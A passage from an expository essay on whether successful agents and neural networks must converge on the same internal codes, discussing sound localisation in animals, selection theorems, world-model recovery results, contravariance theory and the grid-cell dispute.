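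They also compared the errors with those of real animals. For cats, the balance of the two halves gave an average error of about 5 degrees in quiet conditions, while real cats err by about 2 to 4. For humans the error was at least 10 degrees, compared with about 5 for real listeners, although the simulation had to assume how the peaks are distributed in humans because nobody knows. Injuries also provide evidence, because cats and people who lose the inferior colliculus (the main hearing centre of the midbrain) on one side have trouble locating sounds mainly on the opposite side. If the brain had to compare the two halves, one would expect trouble on both sides.

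Listening tests provide some support for the idea that the brain compares activity in its two halves. People hear quiet sounds as closer to the middle than loud ones with the same time difference. A comparison of firing rates predicts this, because quiet sounds raise activity less above its resting level, whereas a map of time differences predicts no such shift. The simulations and the listening tests are compatible if the brain combines firing rates but gives some neurons more weight than others.

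Both theoretical results can be correct because they concern different tasks. Two groups of similar neurons may be best for detecting a small change in direction when nothing else changes, while a more varied population is better for finding the direction of an unfamiliar sound. A description of the function therefore has to include what the animal must ignore as well as what it must detect. Otherwise, a code can look optimal for a task that no wild animal faces.

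### What happens after the midbrain

José Luis Peña and colleagues argued in 2019 that the owl's code and the mammal's have much in common when the comparison includes the readout, the later steps that turn neural activity into behaviour. The owl's midbrain contains a map, but the neurons that receive its output and help turn the head respond broadly to sounds on one side or the other. At that stage, the balance between two populations could indicate direction, as in the two-channel scheme for mammals.

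A simple readout shows how a map can lead to a balance between left and right. It multiplies each neuron's preferred direction by the neuron's activity, counting directions to the right as positive and those to the left as negative. Adding the results amounts to subtracting the size of the left-hand total from the right-hand total. Dividing this difference by the total activity gives an estimate of the sound's direction.

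The resemblance has limits. In this readout, a neuron that prefers 60 degrees counts twice as much as one that prefers 30, so it matters which neuron fired. That is why the readout can work for an owl even though Lesica and colleagues found that a plain sum of the owl's activity does not. Owls and mammals also use different representations in the early stages and convert them to a balance differently.

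The code also changes along the pathway in gerbils, but in the opposite direction. In their midbrains, most peaks lie near or beyond the edge of the natural range. In the auditory cortex, researchers have found peaks spread evenly across the range, so tracking individual neurons gives a good estimate of direction. Someone who compared the gerbil's cortex with the owl's head-turning neurons could conclude that the gerbil has the place code and the owl has the two channels.

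## What selection theorems require two capable agents to share

Recordings from owls and gerbils show which codes those animals use, but not whether an animal with the same head and hearing could have succeeded with a different one. Settling that would take an argument about every possible agent that does the task well, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. The AI alignment theorist John Wentworth named such arguments selection theorems and proposed a programme for finding them in his post *Selection Theorems* (2021).

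Wentworth asks what features agents will have if a process selects those that succeed across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market that bankrupts bad traders. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of his ideas for newcomers, gives the example of two cleaning robots. One treats its camera image as the room, so a photograph of another room held up to the camera can make it behave as if it were in that room. The other remembers its surroundings and moves to get a better view. A manufacturer who keeps the more reliable prototypes will end up with robots that remember, but a selection theorem would have to prove that every sufficiently reliable robot remembers its surroundings.

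Wentworth uses "features" to mean an agent's "type signature", a term borrowed from programming. It covers the data structures that represent the agent's parts (its goals, for example), the inputs and outputs that pass between the parts, and the relation between this abstract description and the physical system. Most of this belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, so the programme's subject is well below the level of function.

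Existing selection theorems rarely establish what an agent's inner workings must be like. Wentworth's main example is the coherence theorems, a family of results about agents that bet. If no other strategy would do at least as well as the agent's in every outcome and better in some, the agent chooses as if it gave each outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how good it is) and picked the bet with the highest average utility. Wentworth notes that the theorems tie these numbers to the agent's inner workings only by "behavioral equivalence", so the agent may not store any such numbers. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture.

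### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the best-known attempt to prove that success requires a model in 1970, under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, a rule that always picks the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this rule as a model because it assigns an action to every state, but it can assign the same action to all of them.

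A regulator that has to keep the flow through a pipe as steady as possible while the upstream pressure varies can shut the valve, which holds the flow at zero at every pressure. This policy is deterministic and makes the flow completely predictable, but nobody could learn anything about the pressure from it. The theorem therefore requires two regulators to share nothing beyond consistency, which is close to the kind of law Shapiro called numbingly dull. A more informative theorem has to start from a task that a constant policy fails.

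Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt used a much harder task in 2024. They proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. For example, someone who has only noticed that low barometer readings and rain go together can forecast rain quite well. But if the needle jams, only a person who knows that the weather moves the needle, and not the reverse, will realize that the reading no longer means anything. Two such agents are alike in what they know, because each has to match the same world, but the theorem does not specify how either of them stores that knowledge.

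### Recovering a world model from choices

The 2025 result, by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, so δ is its regret.

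From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues compute an estimate of each transition probability P, and prove that its error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a regret of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when goals have up to 51 steps and about 0.033 when they have up to 501. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it stays within its regret bound on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If the transition's probability is 0.001, the limit on the error at 501 steps is about 0.002, twice the probability, so two competent agents could disagree about whether the event ever happens.

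The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model, because its best policy is compatible with any value of a transition probability. Pursuing new goals takes less knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent can plan perfectly with a table of transition probabilities that leaves open which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, if the barometer's needle never jammed, the table might not show whether the weather moves the needle or the needle changes the weather.

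### Turning prediction into bets

Real agents are usually good at some goals and hopeless at others, sometimes choose at random, and see only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves selection theorems for such agents, assuming only that their regret is low on average over a specified set of tests.

Each test turns a prediction into a two-way bet. It consists of a series of actions and an event that might follow them. Before the actions begin, the agent reports either that the event will happen or that it won't, and it succeeds if the report turns out right. Let p be the event's probability. The margin m is the distance between p and one half, and w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse with ½ − m, so the agent's overall success rate is ½ + m − 2mw. Regret is the shortfall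 as a fraction of the best achievable rate:

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.75, so the margin is 0.25 and the fraction on the right is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. An agent with a regret of 0.02 on this bet must have w = 0.02 ÷ ⅔ = 0.03, and it succeeds 73.5% of the time, compared with a best possible rate of 75%. The fraction grows with the margin, so if the regret is 0.02 and the margin is at least 0.25, the probability of the wrong bet is at most 0.03. But when p is 0.51, an agent with the same regret can pick the wrong side half the time.

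If 0.02 is only an average over many bets, the limit loosens in inverse proportion to the share of bets that are clear-cut. For example, if half the bets have margins of at least 0.25, the average probability of error on those bets is at most 0.06.

### From bets to transition probabilities

For environments that the agent observes fully, Nayebi uses bets about counts, as Richens and colleagues had done. Each bet concerns a state, an action and a possible next state. The agent has to try the action in that state n times, and its first move commits it to betting either that at most k of the attempts will lead to that next state or that more than k will. The experimenter repeats the bet for every k from 0 to n.

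With a transition probability of 0.3 and 100 attempts, an ideal agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 29 and on "at most k" from 30 upwards. Subtracting a half from its 30 bets on "more" and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.295. If the agent chooses at random, the sum of its probabilities of betting on "more" replaces the count of bets.

Nayebi proves that the error of this estimate, averaged over all transitions, is at most

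t/√n + (average regret)/c

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here c is the fraction from the regret formula at whatever margin one chooses as the dividing line, and t is a constant that depends on the same margin. At 0.25, c is two-thirds and t is about 1.73. The part with t covers the values of k near the switching point, where the bets are almost even and regret hardly constrains the agent. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the two terms come to about 0.017 and 0.03. More attempts shrink only the first of these. The allowance for regret remains however long the goals become, which is the price of assuming competence on average and not on every goal.

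Whether an error of 0.047 is small depends on the number of states in the environment. With 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1 and so average 0.05, which means that guessing zero for every transition probability would give an average error of 0.05. With 1,000 states, the same guess would give an average error of 0.001.

An agent can exploit this by always committing to "at most k" and then wandering at random. It will eventually make all the attempts, because it can reach every state from every other, and it will usually win the bet, because most transitions in a large environment are rare or impossible. With 1,000 states and many attempts, its average regret is about 0.001 or less. This is consistent with the theorem, since estimating every transition probability as zero is that accurate on average. But constant policies, the old weakness of the good regulator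 theorem, can still qualify unless the regret is well below 1 divided by the number of states. In his results on partly observed environments, Nayebi guards against constant policies by requiring that each of the two bets is clearly right reasonably often. The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids the problem because it requires low regret on every goal, and an agent that always makes the same bet fails some goals almost completely.

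### Two agents with one policy

Both recovery methods take the agent's choices as their only input. If two agents make the same choices in every situation and for every goal, each method gives the same world model for both, whatever is inside them. No estimate based only on choices can distinguish an agent that stores the transition probabilities and works out a plan each time from one that makes the same choices using a table that lists the right choice for every goal and situation but contains no probabilities.

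Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They contrast their method with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Researchers in that field look for features of the world in a network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs), then alter those activations to see whether the behaviour changes to match. Because Richens and colleagues' method needs only the agent's choices, it works on a network whose insides are secret, but it can only establish a fact about function.

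Probably no real agent has room for the giant table, but the theorems assume nothing about memory. Even with the table ruled out, many compact agents that differ from one another would remain. For example, one planner might search forwards from the present state and another backwards from the goal, and they would make the same choices whenever both found the best plan.

Experiments could still distinguish such agents, as Kawasaki's experiments with false signals ruled out procedures the electric fish might have used. If a door that used to open is locked, an agent that plans from stored probabilities can correct one number and adjust all its plans, while an agent with a table of choices has to correct every entry that involved the door. But this evidence comes from a changed environment, and the recovery theorems start from behaviour in a fixed one.

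### What the bets leave undecided

How closely the agents must match in function depends on how finely the tests divide cases, which is the problem of grain again. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows this with a simple world. The agent first sees a blank screen, which then shows 0 forever with probability r and 1 forever otherwise. The agent's actions have no effect.

If r is 0.6 in one such world and 0.9 in another, the same betting rule is best in both. For any event the test names, the agent should bet that it will happen if a run of zeros would satisfy it, and against it otherwise. A perfect bettor therefore makes identical bets in the two worlds. An observer who could see as many of these bets as they liked could infer that r is greater than one half, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9.

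Nayebi's remedy is to have the agent choose between the bet and each of several lotteries with known odds. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with winning chances of 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. In the 0.6 world, the agent should prefer a bet on zeros to the six worst lotteries, and in the 0.9 world to the nine worst. The share of lotteries it turns down is the estimate of the probability. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of these estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a perfect agent, this bound is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05.

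However, no set of bets settles everything. Suppose a lamp has a switch and a hidden coin. In one version, the lamp lights if the coin lands heads, and the switch does nothing. In the other, turning the switch on reverses what the coin would have done. In both versions, the lamp lights half the time, whether the switch is on or off. Now suppose it lights while the switch is off. Had the switch been on, the lamp would still have lit in the first version but not in the second. Nayebi uses an example with this structure to prove that perfect knowledge of what actions lead to is not, in general, enough to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Two equally capable agents may therefore disagree about such questions.

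### What an agent must remember

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings may need to remember what it saw earlier. For such agents, Nayebi's results concern internal states as well as choices. Suppose a robot passes a coloured light and then walks down a corridor to a junction that looks the same whichever colour the light was. The east door at the junction opens with probability 0.75 if the light was green and 0.25 if it was red.

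A robot whose memory is in the same state after either light must bet the same way on the door. If it bets with probability q that the door will open, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after green and q after red, which averages to one half whatever q is. Since the margin is 0.25, each wrong bet has a regret of at least two-thirds, so the robot's average regret is at least one-third.

Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalizes this to pairs of histories that end in the same observation, where a history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Suppose we draw a pair and a test at random, and let A be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories even though the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.25. The agent's regret over such pairs is then at least A/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.02 makes such a merge in at most 6% of draws. The cleaning robot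 that is fooled by photographs merges histories in this way because its only memory is its current image.

An agent's memory sorts histories into classes, with two histories in the same class if they leave the agent in the same internal state. The task also sorts histories, according to which confident bets they call for. If the agent has low regret, its memory must preserve nearly all the task's divisions, though it may add others.

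This partly constrains the agent's representations, which belong to Marr's algorithmic level. A cash register, for example, must distinguish thirty-seven from thirty-eight, but it can do so in decimal or binary. Two further results that Nayebi derives are also partial constraints. If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each group needs, which he calls informational modularity. This doesn't require separate parts, since a single tangled code could hold all the distinctions. If conditions change in a way that reverses the best bets, the agent must keep track of which conditions hold. Nayebi compares the lasting variables that do this to the functional role of emotions, without claiming that agents feel anything. The result doesn't specify where or how the agent stores these variables.

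### The same distinctions in different codes

Nayebi's Corollary 5 comes closest to a theorem about convergence. It concerns two memories that each support policies with regret as close to zero as one likes. Each memory must also be minimal, meaning that it separates two histories only if they call for different confident bets. For nearly every pair that calls for different confident bets, the tests must include one where opposite bets are clearly right. Under these conditions, both memories sort histories into exactly the same classes as the task does. The state of either memory therefore determines the state of the other, so the two are invertible recodings of each other.

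Such a recoding can still hide large differences. For example, the robot's corridor could have four possible lights and its junction three doors, each of which opens with probability 0.75 after some lights and 0.25 after the others. Two robots remember the lights as follows.

| Light | Doors likely to open | Robot A's two units | Robot B's four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | east, north | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
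| Blue | east, west | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Yellow | north, west | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Red | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Both robots distinguish the four lights and nothing else, so both memories are minimal, and the table gives the recoding between them. But the robots have to use their memories in different ways. To bet on the west door, robot B can add its second and third units and check whether the total is 1. Robot A has to check whether its two units differ, which no weighted sum of them can do. For the east door, robot A needs only its first unit, while robot B again has to add two units.

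The codes are also less alike than "recoding" may suggest. Robot A's units can be calculated from robot B's by simple addition, but no linear map plus a shift gives B's units from A's. Corollary 5 therefore does not guarantee that such maps can convert each code into the other. Nor does it guarantee that the units of two networks correspond one to one, which requires further assumptions about the networks. It also does not limit the steps by which a robot updates its memory as it walks.

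### Is memory ever minimal?

Nayebi assumes minimality and does not test it. Suppose this assumption fails because robot A also remembers how long it has been walking, and robot B also remembers the wallpaper. Both can work out which light they passed, so they share the distinctions the task requires. But nobody could reconstruct the wallpaper from robot A's memory or the walking time from robot B's, so neither memory translates into the other. Without minimality, the most one can prove is that two agents share a coarse set of distinctions, which each may refine differently.

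Taken literally, the minimality condition would fail for almost any neural network. A network's activations are numbers with many decimal places, so two different histories will rarely leave all of them exactly equal. We could restore minimality by treating all activation patterns that lead to the same bets as a single memory state, but that would assume most of what the theorem is meant to prove. If we describe each agent only by the distinctions the task needs, we should expect two successful agents to have the same description.

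Whether a memory is minimal also depends on the set of tests. An agent that can choose correctly among ten lotteries has to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one. A minimal memory for simple bets must merge histories that differ only in that way, provided that both chances fall on the same side of the dividing line. An agent that can do more than the tests require is therefore likely to fail the minimality condition. One such animal is the electric fish *Sternopygus*, which can learn to detect the sign of a frequency difference but never uses this ability to avoid jamming.

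Nearly even bets cause a subtler problem. With the dividing line at 0.25, chances of 0.6 and 0.4 both count as too close to call, so a minimal memory has to merge two histories that differ only in this respect. But the best bets for the two histories are opposite, so merging them causes an average regret of at least one-sixth on that test. If such pairs occur with any regularity, regret cannot approach zero. The conditions of Corollary 5 can therefore hold together only if the task contains almost no such pairs, which is more likely in a quiz with clear answers than in most real-life tasks.

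Researchers could test an approximate version by training a network, choosing pairs of histories that call for the same bets, and checking whether a simple classifier can tell the histories apart using the network's activations. If it can, the network is storing more than the task requires. A network with barely enough units for its task might store close to the minimum, because it has no room for anything else, but one with spare capacity is under much less pressure to discard information it doesn't need.

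### What success requires and what training finds

None of these theorems involves gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks usually learn. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections in the direction that most reduces its error. When Nayebi writes that regret vanishes, he means that policies with arbitrarily low regret exist, which doesn't imply that any training procedure will find them. Wentworth allowed for this from the start, saying that a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection" and may just describe what the best agents are like.

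DragonGod, a commenter on Wentworth's post, counts this as a strength and compares selection theorems to a classic result about sorting. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n, whatever hardware it runs on. The analogy is apt, but it also shows a limitation, because the sorting result doesn't predict whether a programmer who has never heard of mergesort will come up with it or with another method that is just as fast.

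The gap matters less once a network exists, because if its measured regret on the relevant tests is low, the theorem applies however the network was produced. The gap matters a good deal for forecasts. Nayebi expects features such as predictive states and specialized modules to appear in AI systems of different designs as they become more capable, which also assumes that training will lower regret on the tests that demand those features. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. A network trained on other tasks may never have faced the relevant tests.

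Structure can also appear where the theorem does not require it. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random exploration, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about their world models. The recovered models still had low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal length at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. Nayebi's later theorem for average regret partly explains this result. However, a small artificial environment is weak evidence about large networks.

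Gradient descent may also favour some successful solutions over others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. The theorems allow both robot A's code and robot B's, but a training procedure might nearly always produce one of them. The way two networks were trained would then make them match more closely than their task required. Thomas Kwa, commenting on Wentworth's post about two years after it appeared, thought that work on inductive bias did not yet have good applications.

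## Whether hard tasks force networks to match unit by unit

Under Nayebi's Corollary 5, two agents can store the same distinctions in codes as different as those of robots A and B. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) gave an informal reason to expect closer agreement on hard tasks. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the less its solutions differ.

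They compare the task of telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background with the task of sorting photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 categories. A network could do the first by counting dark pixels or looking for corners, but neither method would work well on photographs of dogs in every pose and light. Networks that succeed with the photographs are therefore more likely to resemble one another, and to resemble the visual system of primates, which also recognize objects well.

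Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions than the easier one, and they accept that this makes the principle a tautology. But the solutions to the harder task need not be more alike. Requiring a program to sort a million items within a second rules out many slow methods but leaves both mergesort and quicksort. The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked, since a system that recognizes faces may be unable to translate French, and vice versa.

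Neuroscientists often study a simplified version of a task because it is easier to control. Based on the principle, Cao and Yamins recommend difficult, natural tasks instead. They warn that a simplified task may have many unrelated solutions, so a model that performs it reveals little about the brain.

### From matching layers to matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems. They want to explain, among other things, why networks trained only to name the object in a photograph develop early units that respond to edges at particular angles. Many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, do the same. Training rewards only the final answer, so it is not obvious why single units near the start should resemble neurons.

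In these networks, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. It then passes this sum through a nonlinear function, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns network A's sums into network B's for every input, without merging any of A's states. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A can be matched to a different unit in B that has the same sum, up to rescaling.

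Suppose the sums in A's two units are x and y, and the sums in B's two units are x + y and x − y. The layers are weakly aligned, because adding and subtracting converts one pair into the other, but no unit in A has a partner in B. If y stays at 1 while x rises from −3 to 3, the output of A's first unit is zero until x reaches 0 and then climbs, so its graph has a kink at 0. The outputs of B's units have kinks at −1 and 1, and no weighted sum of them has a kink at 0. So if A's next layer gives any weight to A's first unit, its sums will have a kink that B's next layer cannot reproduce.

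An affine map between the next layers can't remove the kink either, because eliminating the change of slope would mean merging different states. Two networks can therefore be weakly aligned at two consecutive layers only if their kinks fall in the same places, and then the units that produce the kinks must match one to one.

The argument covers only what Yamins and Nayebi call "used" units. A unit is used if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, the next layer gives its output nonzero weight, and its kink can be distinguished from other units' kinks. A unit whose sum is always negative contributes nothing. If the sum is always positive, the unit passes it on unchanged, so the next layer could do without that unit's nonlinearity.

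This gives a way to measure difficulty. Let m be the smallest number of used units in a layer with which any network of a given design can solve the task to a given accuracy. If A solves the task that well, and A and B are exactly weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

matched share of A's layer ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. Suppose the task requires 60 used units and the layer has 100. Any network that solves the task uses at least 60, and each of them has a partner, so at least 60% of the layer matches. The other 40 may be idle, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. If A happens to use 85 units, all 85 have partners. In a layer of 600 units with the same requirement, the guarantee falls to 10%.

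Difficulty explains less of the agreement between networks than the principle suggests. The units match because the theorem assumes the networks are weakly aligned, and difficulty only sets a minimum for how many match. A task that requires 60 used units need not require any particular 60, so two networks could both succeed using 60 units with kinks in quite different places. Those networks would not be weakly aligned, so the theorem would not apply to them.

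The theorem also requires inputs that vary continuously, because a kink shows up only when inputs cross it gradually. It doesn't apply to robots A and B because their four lights are four isolated inputs. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, where a unit produces a region of curvature instead of a kink.

Real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so there is an approximate version:

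matched share ≥ m/d − (e/κ)²/d

Here e combines the errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and κ is a positive constant that depends on the family of networks and on how close a match has to be. In the example with 60 required units out of 100, the guarantee falls to 51% if e is three times κ, and disappears if e is eight times κ. As training brings two networks into weak alignment, all the required units must eventually match. But the proof doesn't give κ's value, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated it for any standard network, so nobody can yet say how small the errors have to be.

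### Working backwards from the last layer

The first theorem doesn't explain why two networks should be weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi draw on an experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who compared image networks trained from different random starting weights. At each layer, two networks' sums before the nonlinear step were close to a linear match. The match became much worse after that step and recovered in the next layer's sums. This is called "zippering" because the alternation resembles the teeth of a zip.

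The zippering theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer and derives strong alignment at the earlier ones. The last layer's sums in network A are a weighted total of the outputs from A's previous layer. The affine map lets us also write them as a weighted total of the outputs from B's previous layer. Both totals are the same function of the network's input, so they have the same kinks. If the networks are minimal, meaning that no unit is redundant, each unit contributes a distinct kink, which a unit in the other network must also produce. The previous layer therefore matches unit by unit, and the same argument applies one layer further back.

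Two networks that give identical outputs for every input are already aligned at the last layer. So if they are also minimal, they have the same units throughout, apart from exceptional cases. A programming language can express both mergesort and quicksort, two different algorithms for sorting a list. A fixed stack of simple layers allows far fewer procedures, so the function it computes can determine the algorithm and even the units that carry it out.

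Some of the exceptions depend on coincidences among the weights. Yamins and Nayebi describe two small softplus networks that produce the same output through different intermediate units, an example that the AI model ChatGPT-5.5-Pro took several hours to find. A network of that shape has 15 parameters, and the example works only if three of them are exactly −1, 0 and 0. Weights drawn at random would meet such conditions with probability zero. But training does not draw weights at random, and it is an open question whether it favours the exceptions, though Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should.

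ReLU networks have a further problem, because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. Suppose one unit's sum is x, while another's is x when x ≥ −1 and 3x + 2 when x < −1. Both units output zero whenever x is negative, so later layers cannot distinguish them, yet their sums differ. The ReLU version of the theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the task reveals enough of each unit's kinks to reconstruct its sum everywhere. It also assumes that all the kinks of one unit match those of a single partner, a condition that Yamins and Nayebi themselves call "clobberingly strong".

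When the last layers agree only approximately, the error can grow through the earlier layers. Suppose the error is 0.01 at the last layer and at most doubles with each step back. If the layers have 100 units and a match must score at least 0.9 out of 1 to count, the simplest form of the bound guarantees that 90% of units match five layers back and 59% match six layers back. It guarantees no matches seven layers back. The doubling is only an illustration, but many modern networks have dozens of layers over which the error could grow.

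### Is convergence "probably inevitable"?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergent evolution between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, provided that brains are close to minimal and training does not favour the exceptions.

The networks have to share a layered design, but this requirement is fairly flexible. The proofs also cover networks of different depths, whose layers can be paired up, and circuits with loops, which can be treated as longer networks that reuse the same weights. They extend to transformers, the design behind most language models, although the running total passed from block to block aligns only weakly. A brain is still very different from a stack of weighted sums and ReLUs, and the theorems don't establish how closely it has to resemble one for them to apply.

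Agreement at the last layer is a strong assumption, because two networks can solve the same task without computing the same function. Both can always name the right object but differ in how strongly they favour it over the runner-up, and no affine map need relate those differences. In brains, it is also unclear which layer is last, since an animal uses what it sees for much more than naming things.

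Minimality matters most for large networks, which have far more weights than they seem to need. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the number of required units should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of weights, and they expect this ratio often to be moderate or high. Larger language models keep reducing their errors, which they take as a sign that the added capacity is useful. However, the added units may be useful without being required, because spare units can help training find good solutions even if a narrower network could in principle do as well. Engineers can often remove many units from a trained network with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the ratio is sometimes low. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring the ratio by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

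They speculate that evolution favours minimal circuits in brains because such circuits save energy. But brains must also tolerate noise and cell death, and spare copies help with both. "Probably inevitable" seems too strong for brains until someone measures how redundant they are. For oversized networks, the theorems still support the weaker expectation that any units the task requires will match if the networks' layers already agree closely.

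### Grid cells in networks that track position

A dispute about navigation tests whether the informal principle holds for single units. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain's medial entorhinal cortex. Each one fires when the animal reaches any point on a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Grid cells probably help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration.

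Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that recurrent networks (networks with loops) develop hexagonal grid cells when they learn path integration with firing rates that cannot be negative. If the task alone produced these cells, they would be strong evidence of convergence, because nobody would have built in the hexagonal pattern.

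In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the task of tracking position does not produce grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the design, the training method and the format of the position output. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit. The search concentrated on settings already known to produce grids, so if anything it overstated how often they appear.

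The form of the position output mattered most. Networks that output their position as coordinates developed no grid cells. Neither did networks whose output units each responded in a simple bump around a preferred spot, like an idealized place cell. Place cells are neurons in the nearby hippocampus that fire at one or a few places. Grid cells appeared when the target for each output unit was a narrow bump minus a wider one, which leaves a ring of reduced activity around the preferred spot.

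Even the heights of the two bumps mattered. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier publications described bumps of equal height, while the code scaled each bump to the same total across the output units. If the wider bump is twice as wide, equal totals make it a quarter as high. The two bumps then cancel on average, and what remains is strongest at one spacing, which favours a repeating pattern. With equal heights, the wide bump's total is four times the narrow one's, so a uniform component dominates and no lattice forms. In a dense search of the heights at which lattices are theoretically possible, only one run out of 1,086 scored better than the successful targets, and two runs that differed from it only in their random start did not.

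The grids also lacked features of real ones. Nearly every network had only one module, and its spacing depended on the width of the target bump, which the programmer chose. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each output unit several firing fields of varied sizes, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grids.

Yamins and Nayebi joined Sorscher and colleagues in a reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which disputed the claim that grid cells are fragile and reassessed the simulations in light of earlier theory. That theory had already tied the lattice to conditions such as nonnegative firing. Failures without those conditions therefore do not refute the theory, but they do count against the simpler claim that path integration is enough to produce the lattice. The many failures within the range the theory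 allows are harder to dismiss.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their challenge in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), arguing that researchers had built the grid-like tuning into the networks by means unrelated to path integration. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

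Part of the dispute is about what a linear match can establish. Nayebi and colleagues had earlier found that path-integrating networks, once fitted with a linear map, predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks with more varied activity scored higher simply because the linear map had more signals to combine. Across several designs, networks whose activity had more independent dimensions did score higher, though Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence. Yamins and Nayebi answer a similar worry about vision by pointing out that successive layers of a network match successive brain areas in order, which high dimensionality alone would not explain.

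The grid-cell results don't contradict the theorems. A network that outputs coordinates and one that outputs bumps both represent position, but no affine map turns coordinates into bumps, so their last layers are not weakly aligned. At a fine level of description, the two networks compute different functions. The runs that differed only in their random initialization had identical targets, but they would be counterexamples only if the networks were nearly minimal and their outputs agreed closely.

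The results needn't contradict the contravariance principle either. Schaeffer and colleagues say that path integration is "not a sufficiently constraining task", and they would expect single units to match only where the demands of the task outweigh everything specific to each system. But a defender of the principle could explain any failure to converge by calling the task too easy, so a test of the principle has to measure difficulty before comparing the solutions. The number of units a task requires could serve as that measure, but someone would first have to estimate it for path integration.

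Adding demands seems to help. Later models that combine path integration with an efficient code for position often produce grid-like units, and some versions with a nonlinear measure of efficiency produce several modules. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a set of conditions that may be enough, including a code that covers an enormous range of positions and corrects its own errors. These two requirements make the task harder in Cao and Yamins's sense. Another condition, that activity is never negative, limits the parts rather than the task, because a neuron cannot have a negative firing rate whatever it computes.

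## Neural networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 5 + 10 is 3. Researchers train small neural networks on this task because they know exactly what the networks should compute and can inspect every unit. In 2023, one group concluded that networks with slightly different designs had learned different algorithms. By the end of 2025, another group had concluded, partly by re-examining two of the first group's trained networks, that the same designs all learn one algorithm.

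### Numbers on a circle

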